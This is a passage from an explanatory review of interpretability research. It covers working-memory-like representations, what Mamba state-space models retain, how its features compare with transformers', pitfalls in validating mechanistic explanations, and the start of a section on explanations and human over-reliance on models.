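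The J-space's capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory, which Dehaene and Naccache put at three or four items. The J-space has 25 active vectors, but the experiments with word lists suggest that it holds only one or two separate ideas per layer. These counts may be too low, because the J-space can miss concepts that no single token expresses.

Some evidence suggests that the J-space helps connect distant parts of a text. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy J-space content between positions most strongly and faithfully. They then inserted a concept while the model read a question and asked the model to report any inserted thought. Disabling these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them. In a preliminary experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, the first word of a sequence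 determined the last. Suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title is a stronger claim than "working memory". It comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised systems in the brain share information through one limited channel. In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but do not yet accept that these form one connected system. J-lens vectors affect unusually many parts of the network, but this could partly be because the lens selects directions for their effect on later output. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Suppressing part of the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own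 experience flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect on descriptions of other people's experience. This suggests that the J-space supports language about experience regardless of whose it is.

"Working memory" is therefore a good description of how the J-space holds intermediate results between layers. The key-value cache, together with the attention heads that search it, is the closer counterpart to memory across a text.

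## What do state-space models keep, and what do they forget?

A state-space model such as Mamba carries only a fixed-size state from one token to the next, so it cannot recover information about earlier tokens once the state has lost it.

### Why a fixed-size state loses information

A model can distinguish two texts later only if they leave it in different states. A state of S numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(S·b) values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. When L · log₂ V is greater than S · b, some texts must share a state, and no later computation can recover from that state which of them the model read.

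This limit is high, even for small models. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) lists the state sizes of several Mamba models. The smallest model has 130 million parameters, and its state holds 1,536 × 16 numbers in each of 24 layers, or 589,824 in total. At 16 bits each, that is 9.4 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so in theory the state has room for about 600,000 tokens.

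In practice Mamba loses information much sooner. Its training rewards it for predicting the next token, not for storing the text, and each update makes the old state fade by multiplying it by A. The compromise is easier to see in an older family of state-space models, described in *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026). Their state consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the past input, and a weighting function determines which parts of the past the polynomial fits closely. Mamba also keeps some parts of its past better than others, but its learned state doesn't directly show which ones.

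### Rebuilding a text from the state

Hossain and colleagues tested what trained Mamba language models keep from ordinary text. They had a frozen model read a passage and saved the final state of every layer, along with a small buffer of the most recent inputs. They then trained a second copy of Mamba, the decoder, to reproduce the passage from this saved state, using 200,000 passages from a version of Mamba's training data. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens.

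They scored the results with ROUGE F1, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The 130M model scored 98.6 on passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 tokens and 66.6 on 256. The score at 256 tokens also depended on the kind of text:

| Text | ROUGE F1 at 256 tokens, 130M model |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American English | 59.7 |
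| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

On passages of 4 tokens, the two dialects scored almost the same (99.7 and 99.6).

For individual tokens, the researchers computed an omission rate:

omission rate = 1 − (occurrences in the reconstruction / occurrences in the original)

If "42" occurs four times in a passage and once in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 75%. In news articles, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, 50.8% with the 130M model and 22.7% with the 1.4B model. Among names, organisations had the highest rates, 35.8% and 12.3% with the same two models. Wrong numbers were typically two or three characters long and needed two characters changed to match the original, so near misses were rare.

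Hossain and colleagues also write that tokens at the start of a passage went missing up to six times as often as those at the end, although one of their figure captions gives the opposite order. Mabrok and Zafari's *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) supports the version in the text. They used the matrices A, B and C to calculate how strongly each token can affect later outputs, and found a strong bias towards recent tokens in three trained Mamba models. They did not test this bias by intervening.

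Rarity may explain part of the pattern. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", occurred about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate.

### Did the model forget, or did the decoder fail?

A number can be missing from a reconstruction because the state lost it or because the decoder could not extract it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that decoder errors cannot be serious, because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as worse memory for longer texts. But a weak decoder would also reconstruct longer texts less accurately.

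The decoder failed in one of the paper's own tests, which gave the model a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The decoder nearly always wrote the right token, but it usually stopped in the right place only at length 4. At every other length it typically continued to the 300-token limit. Each decoder had trained on passages of only one length, so it could have learned where to stop without any information from the state. The random numbers raise a similar doubt, because a decoder trained on ordinary text had probably never written anything like them. The 790M model also did better than the 1.4B model at two of the lengths, even though its state is smaller.

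A decoder can also produce the right word when the state hasn't kept it. This decoder is itself a language model, so it can often guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but it can't guess a phone number. The gap between numbers and determiners therefore partly reflects how predictable they are. Consistent with this, the researchers found more omissions in passages to which the model assigned lower probability. Having a second decoder write the passages without the state would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

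The experiment is good evidence that numbers and rare names are harder to recover from Mamba's state than common words, but weaker evidence that the state has lost them. A 256-token passage contains about 4,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what the state could hold, so the losses are not due to limited capacity.

### Stored too weakly

*Beyond State Capacity* uses interventions to separate failures to store information from failures to read it. The researchers gave two trained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a made-up phonebook and asked for one person's number. They named the person before the phonebook began, so the model had to store only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook got longer. Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

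The two prompts differ by one word, so their effects inside the model are easy to compare. The researchers replaced the phone numbers in the task with professions and trained probes to read the answer from the state after the model had passed the entry. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the entry had the extra word. Without it, less of the answer entered the state in a form the probes could read.

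The researchers then changed the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token enters the state. When they copied Δ for the ten digits of the phone number from the run with the extra word into the run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the easier prompt. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the harder prompt. Multiplying Δ at those digits could make accuracy nearly perfect, and reducing it enough brought accuracy close to zero.

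Mamba computes Δ from the current token's representation alone, so a layer can store the right number strongly only if that representation already indicates that this is the entry to keep. With the extra word, a probe could detect this after one or two layers. Without it, detection took nearly ten layers to level off, and Δ reflected the information several layers after that. By then the signal had passed some of the layers that matter most for storage. The model never stored the number strongly enough, so it would be misleading to say that it forgot it. These were ordinary trained language models, although the phonebook was artificial.

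### How a small Mamba looks up a value

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how Mamba stores pairs in the first place. They trained small networks on a toy task called associative recall, in which the network reads a list of keys and values and then has to give the value for one of the keys. For example, after A 6 B 3 C 7, the query B should produce 3. The network does this in five steps:

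1. A short convolution, which combines each token with the one before it, puts A next to 6, B next to 3 and C next to 7.
2. The layer compresses each key into fewer numbers. We can use two numbers per key and take the three directions from the superposition example: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C.
3. It multiplies each value by its compressed key and adds the result to the state.
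4. When the query B arrives, the layer compresses it in the same way and compares it with everything in the state.
5. The value with the best match becomes the output.

The second column of the table shows the state after the three pairs. The other columns show the result of comparing that state with each possible query.

| Value | Numbers in the state | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
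| 6 | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The value 3 matches the query B best, so the answer is right. The state needs six numbers, whereas a full table of three keys and three values would need nine. Real networks also compress the values. Their weights treat keys and values differently, so they can ignore neighbours such as 6 and B, which are not a pair.

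An induction head does a similar job in a transformer, but it depends on a head in an earlier layer to attach the previous token. Here the convolution attaches it, so one layer is enough. When Koren and colleagues removed the convolution from a simplified network, recall failed completely.

The table also shows how to read the state. The numbers in the second column look arbitrary, but when we compare them with every possible key, the largest entry in each row reveals a stored pair. Koren and colleagues did this with the trained networks, using the networks' own weights to project the state back onto the vocabulary. The raw state looked random, but the projection closely resembled a table with a mark at each key and value that the network had read. This information couldn't have come from a trained probe, because the method doesn't use one.

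The researchers also checked the weights. Many different sets of weights carry out the same five steps, so they multiplied the weight matrices together in combinations whose products are the same for all of these sets. In a simplified linear network, the products had almost exactly the predicted structure.

### How many facts fit

The entries of −0.5 in the table are interference between keys that share the same two numbers. Each additional fact adds more interference, but some is positive and some negative, so it partly cancels, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of facts.

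Koren and colleagues conclude that the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The logarithm comes in because it takes log₂ V bits to specify one of V values. They also prove that no model with a fixed-size state can avoid this rate of growth, whatever its design. For a single query, the probability of a correct answer is approximately

p ≈ Φ(√(N·D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

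where F is the number of facts, D the size of a token's vector, N the number of state entries per channel, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With V = 1,024, D = 64, N = 16 and F = 16, the first square root is √(1,024/32) = 5.66 and the second is √13.86 = 3.72, so p = Φ(1.93), or about 97%. With 64 facts, the first root falls to 3.58 and p to 44%. Increasing N to 64 brings p back to 97%, so in this case storing four times as many facts takes a state four times as large. Vocabulary size matters much less, because squaring it only doubles the logarithm.

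The researchers derived this formula for the linear network, and it predicted the accuracy of trained linear networks well. Complete one-layer Mamba networks followed the same curve after the researchers fitted one constant. They plotted the best of several training runs, so the formula describes what a network can store, and an average run may achieve less.

For trained language models, the evidence is only qualitative. Pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters had to look up a five-digit number in a list by its eight-letter key. Accuracy fell as the list got longer. The largest model did best, but among the smaller ones accuracy did not consistently increase with size.

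### Mamba as a kind of attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derive Mamba's equivalent of attention weights. Input i contributes to output t with weight Cₜ · Aₜ · … · Aᵢ₊₁ · Bᵢ, where C acts as the query and B as the key. The factors of A, which have no counterpart in standard attention, make an old token's weight fade even if the query matches its key perfectly, much as an LSTM's forget gates make its gradient fade. An old token's weight therefore depends on every token since, whereas a transformer compares the query directly with the old key.

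Mamba also has no softmax, so its attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Each channel of a layer has its own matrix of these weights, which is the sum of N matrices, one for each entry in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer, so researchers who display them usually have to average over many.

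### Heads that gather and heads that aggregate

With both kinds of model in the same form, researchers can compare how they retrieve information. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the first version of Mamba, and Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama.

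Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter from A to D. They found two kinds of head that work together. A gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt retrieves the content collected at the right option's line break.

The researchers removed the later layers of Llama and kept just one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model scored 66% on MMLU. Without either head it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Its score on tests that need knowledge but little retrieval stayed at 39%, so removing the heads did not damage the model in general.

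Both Mamba models use the same two steps. When Bick and colleagues restricted the gather heads to the text of each option and the aggregate heads to the line breaks, accuracy did not fall. Without these restrictions, Mamba's heads are less precise. Gather heads pick up text from outside the option, and aggregate heads also give weight to the tokens around the line breaks. One aggregate head was enough for the reduced Llama to reach 98% of its score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

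To test whether this imprecision causes the difference in performance, the researchers built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to copy the matching layer of Llama. This version did nearly as well as Llama on the knowledge tests (64% against 69%) but much worse on MMLU (33% against 67%). They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most had little effect on the MMLU score or lowered it, but layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised it to 50%. Replacing only one head in that layer raised it to 44%.

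Bick and colleagues conclude that a few heads account for the gap between the two architectures. The experiment only partly supports this, since the best single layer closed half of the gap. The model's layers had also never been trained together, so some of the gap may come from how the model was built.

Models that combine attention and state-space layers seem to leave aggregation to attention. Zamba2-7B has a few attention layers among many Mamba-2 layers. When researchers prevented nine of its attention heads from aggregating, its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, although every Mamba layer was intact.

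### Do Mamba and transformers represent the same things?

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Mamba-130M, a state-space model, and Pythia-70M, a small transformer, while both read 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are "aligned" with a Pythia feature.

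This number doesn't establish that the two models share most of their concepts, though they may well do so. Nagaraj and colleagues scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. They counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the results, and the best score for any pair was 0.41. Two unrelated features that were each active on a random half of the tokens would score about 0.33. The researchers did not measure what scores chance alone would produce, and having 32,768 candidate matches for each Mamba feature makes a high score by chance more likely.

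The features also came from the residual stream, which Mamba has as well, and not from the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, show that the choice between the two matters. They fitted the Jacobian lens to both in trained Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and scored from 0 to 1 how well it revealed the unstated intermediate concepts in six kinds of task.

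In Mamba-2, reading the state worked better than reading the residual stream on all six tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, the scores were 0.795 for the state and 0.460 for the residual stream, and on correcting typing errors they were 0.706 and 0.303. Combining the two readings worked better than reading the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks in every Mamba model. Earlier words also sometimes stayed readable in the state after they had become harder to find in the residual stream.

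Interventions gave a more mixed result. Wang and Reid could edit the state alone and make a model name a different item from the one it had selected. Changing an intermediate step in the model's reasoning was much less reliable. For example, if they changed Brazil to Mexico in the state while the model answered a question about a country's language, the answer should become Spanish, but after such edits the models often just named the new concept. So the state contains these concepts in a form that can affect the output, but it is less clear that the models reason with them in that form.

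### Steering Mamba by scaling its activations

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve trained models by finding and relieving a bottleneck. In Mamba-130M, a measure of how the layers use their parameters peaked sharply at layer 20. They looked there for directions in the activations that varied strongly between inputs, and measured how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. While the model ran, they multiplied the most important directions by 5 and others by 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without adjusting the method for each task.

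The paper's method selected 668 of the layer's 768 directions as the bottleneck, so the bottleneck is not the small set of directions the paper describes. The researchers amplified 590 of the selected directions, which is closer to turning up the whole layer than to adjusting a specific mechanism.

The reported gains are also inconsistent. For Mamba-130M, the researchers report an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, which can't both be right if the units are the same. The 17.5% refers to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in a separate comparison on that test the model scored 72.5% both with and without steering. Steering the neighbouring layers, or random directions in layer 20, lowered the score. The choice of target therefore affected the score, but none of these choices raised it.

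Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch and found that it did better on long texts. They made seven changes to the architecture without testing them separately, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the bottleneck.

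## Can different explanations fit the same model equally well?

Chance could account for much of the 99.98% match between Mamba's features and a transformer's, and similar doubts apply to many other explanations. Researchers usually accept an explanation because it passed a test, such as when a probe is accurate, a feature has a readable description, or a patch changes the answer as predicted. Critics argue that passing proves little if a network without the mechanism would also pass, or if a rival explanation would pass equally well. Both problems occur even when the test intervenes on the network.

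### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had checked so many places that some were bound to match by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing an explanation method in a similar way, by running the whole method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method finds there is false.

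In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps of image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map for the randomized network, so their maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. The plain gradient passed this test, but that is a minimum requirement, and on the string aaab the gradient gave every letter the same score.

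In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then described each feature. They scored each description by asking a language model whether the feature was active on marked words in a set of texts.

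In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions did worse. When the researchers took a trained model and replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred, the scores were close to chance. Apparently a network needs little more than a consistent vector for each word to produce features that are easy to describe.

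The descriptions of the random networks' features may well be true. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained networks' features covered more varied tokens in later layers. Their result shows that a high average readability score is not evidence of learned computation, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

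Probes need the same comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a statistical test with B random networks:

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

Here n is the number of random networks on which the method does at least as well as on the trained one. A small p means that this is rare. If it happens on none of 100 random networks, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, p can still be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

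The test compared trained BERT with 100 random versions of it, and changed the conclusions of two ordinary probing experiments. Probes on every layer of the trained model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model did significantly better only at the middle layers.

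The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of a Pythia model and randomized only the later layers, to separate what each contributes. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names explained about 45% of the variation using the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was much too large to be due to chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

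### A limit on attribution

Researchers can't answer certain questions from some attribution scores, however well they compute them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in 2024 for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of functions equal the sums of its scores for the individual functions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

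The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than chance at inferring how the model behaves, for example whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires the input's score to be 1. But the output could rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it could rise to 2 at an input of 0.5 and still be falling when the input reaches 1. The score is the same in both cases, even though a slightly larger input would raise the output in the first and lower it in the second.

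These scores are still useful for some purposes despite the theorem. On aaab, integrated gradients correctly divided the output among the letters. But to find out what a slightly larger input would do, it is better to run the model on that input.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even when a network contains a mechanism, researchers may find many descriptions of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

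They first ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. In 159 cases, which included both algorithms, every swap of activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted.

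The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

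The disagreement is smaller than these counts suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every algorithm that fitted. In one, the first unit detects "at least one input is 1", the second detects "not both", and the answer is 1 when both conditions hold. In another, the first unit detects "neither", the second detects "both", and the answer is 1 when neither condition holds. The two use the same units and differ only in which values they label 1, so they are the same explanation in different words. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an algorithm can easily fit by accident.

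Other differences are real. In the same network, either of two units could serve as the first one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a simpler case. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and its output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If we set B to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and B does the same if we set A to 0. So three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together.

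Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here that rule doesn't favor either A or B, and it rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description. We can tell the three apart with a different intervention, setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes to 1, but it would have stayed at 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead shows that A isn't the only unit that matters, so only the circuit with both units fits both results.

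### A patch that works through an unused direction

Interventions can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch that copies only one direction of an activation from another run can change the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, although a positive value would cause later layers to shift the answer towards yes. The layer therefore does not affect the answer, which the model computes elsewhere. We now patch the layer's activation from a yes run, (1, 0), into a no run, where it is (−1, 0).

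| What we copy | Activation after the patch | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | none |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | none |
| Both units | (1, 0) | none |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | towards yes |

The yes run has a value of 0.71 along the diagonal, and the no run has a value of −0.71. The patch adds the difference, 1.41, along the diagonal, which raises both units by 1. This activates the second unit, which is never active in a normal run. The patch affects the answer only through this second unit, although only the first unit distinguishes yes from no in normal runs. A researcher who tested only the diagonal direction might conclude that the model stores its answer there.

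Large language models can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 values and combines them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions do not affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about John and Mary. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name to the name-mover heads. Earlier research had found that the feed-forward layer between them contributes very little, but Makelov and colleagues trained a patch to find a direction in that layer that would make the model choose the wrong name, and found one with a considerable effect. They did the same in the residual stream, where the signal was known to pass.

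| Patch | Loss of preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

At 100%, the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong one. If a direction really carries the signal, removing the ignored part should make no difference. Removing it hardly weakened the patch in the residual stream, but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same thing can happen when researchers edit facts. An edit may activate a normally unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which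 would explain why edits work in layers where causal tracing finds nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks arrange their activations. They show that the test of removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output can reject a good direction. In Makelov and colleagues' own example, a network with three hidden units turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, and copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if we first remove the part of the third unit's direction that has no effect on the output, the output rises only to 1.8, so the test would reject the right unit.

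Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of the answers. A small change in probability can halve the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably fail on any other pair.

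The last objection and the three-unit example are both convincing, but neither explains the first two rows of the table, where copying the whole feed-forward layer did not move the answer towards the wrong name but copying one direction within it did. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this is mathematically equivalent to their own explanation, but they find it implausible because their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model. In either case, the direction alone is a poor description of what the layer does in a normal run. Comparing the patch with one that copies the whole layer is an easy way to notice the problem.

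### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map that says which part of an activation stands for which variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this map can be as complicated as necessary. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

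- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation, look up what the algorithm would output, and insert an activation that leads to that output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the map did the computation.

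This trick doesn't work on Hao's counting network, which fails the second condition, so no map could recover the number of a's from its memory. The trick is more likely to work on transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, a newly initialised transformer almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

The researchers then tried to train such maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences of the John and Mary type. The algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses that order to pick the right name. With a flexible non-linear map, the researchers achieved perfect agreement on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured agreement on examples they had not used for training, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not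 have exposed the problem.

The linear maps that most researchers use gave much better results. For the model with 410 million parameters, agreement under a linear map rose roughly with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Even flexible maps sometimes failed in practice. In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% agreement with every map, which the researchers attributed to the map's limited capacity.

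Some networks, such as the small GRUs that store a sequence by scale, don't store information linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss such mechanisms, but if they allow any map, they can confirm whatever they like. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same dilemma arose with probes, and that researchers never resolved it there either.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

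Some philosophers of science hold that several explanations of the same thing can all be true, because they serve different purposes or leave out different details. For example, it is correct to say both that Hao's network keeps a running count and that it adds 0.462 to a memory cell for each "a". However, Méloux and colleagues anticipated this argument and compared only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. Two claims about which units carry a signal can't both be complete if they name different units.

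Others are pragmatic and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the model. Wu and colleagues defend their method partly on these grounds. On this view, it doesn't matter if several explanations work, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

Asking whether any experiment could separate the rival explanations resolves much of the disagreement. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, as they do when only the labels differ, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Explanations that predict different results for some intervention, as with units A and B, were never equally good, and researchers had not yet run the experiment that separates them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that adding experiments can only reduce the number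 of explanations that fit all the results perfectly. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

The right experiment is obvious in a network with two units, but not in a language model, where different backup routes may become active in different contexts and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Until researchers find those interventions, they should report every explanation that still fits rather than pick one. For example, they could say that either of two heads is enough.

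This is a serious objection to claims to have found the one circuit for a behaviour. It is less damaging to more modest claims, such as that a model uses an intermediate concept to answer certain questions and that changing the concept changes the answer.

### Harder tests

Researchers can test an explanation method by applying it to a network whose mechanism is known. Hao built LSTMs by hand to test attribution methods this way. For transformers, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr in 2023, a compiler that turns a short program into weights, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the program. A method that fails on such a network is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence of reliability, because trained networks are messier and often contain several mechanisms that produce the same answer.

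Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose the test that suits their own method. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. In the second part, learned linear directions did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. Ranking high on such a benchmark doesn't show that a method's explanation is the only one that fits the model.

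Using random networks as a baseline takes little compute because researchers only have to train the probe or autoencoder they are testing. For large models, they can randomise only some layers, rotate the activations at one layer, or shuffle the labels. Each of these tests a different claim. For example, researchers shuffle labels to check whether a probe is memorising, and randomise layers to measure how much of the information was already in the word vectors.

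An explanation's predictions are most convincing when they concern new kinds of cases. Sutter and colleagues' random models passed tests on new sentences of a familiar type, so a stronger test would also change the sentence pattern or the kind of intervention. For example, the Sokoban researchers strengthened the weights that extend plans, and their network solved a much larger puzzle.

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions, combined in a single protocol. They treat false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as itself a safety risk. A shared protocol should make it easier to compare studies that currently measure success differently.

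For any claimed mechanism, a reader can ask:

- Which behaviour does it explain, on which inputs, and how much of that behaviour does it leave unexplained?
- How well does the same method do on a network of the same design with random weights?
- Did it correctly predict the results of inputs and interventions that played no part in finding it?
- Which rival explanations did the researchers test, and what experiment would separate those that remain?
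- If it depends on a learned direction or map, how flexible was the search, and what happens when researchers patch the whole layer?

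## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

A doctor or bank clerk who uses a model must decide, case by case, whether to accept its output. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more of the right outputs or fewer of the wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

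Many studies measure trust instead, usually with a questionnaire. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Even a stronger correlation would not show that the added trust was warranted.

### More agreement, but no more right answers

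Suppose a person answers 200 yes-or-no questions with help from a model that is right on 140 of them and wrong on 60. Without explanations, the person accepts 70% of the model's outputs, 120 right and 20 wrong. Rejecting the other 40 wrong outputs gives the right answer, since the questions are yes-or-no, so the person gets 120 + 40 = 160 questions right. With explanations, the person accepts 85% of the outputs. The table shows two ways this could happen.

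| | Right outputs accepted (of 140) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 60) | Agreement | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
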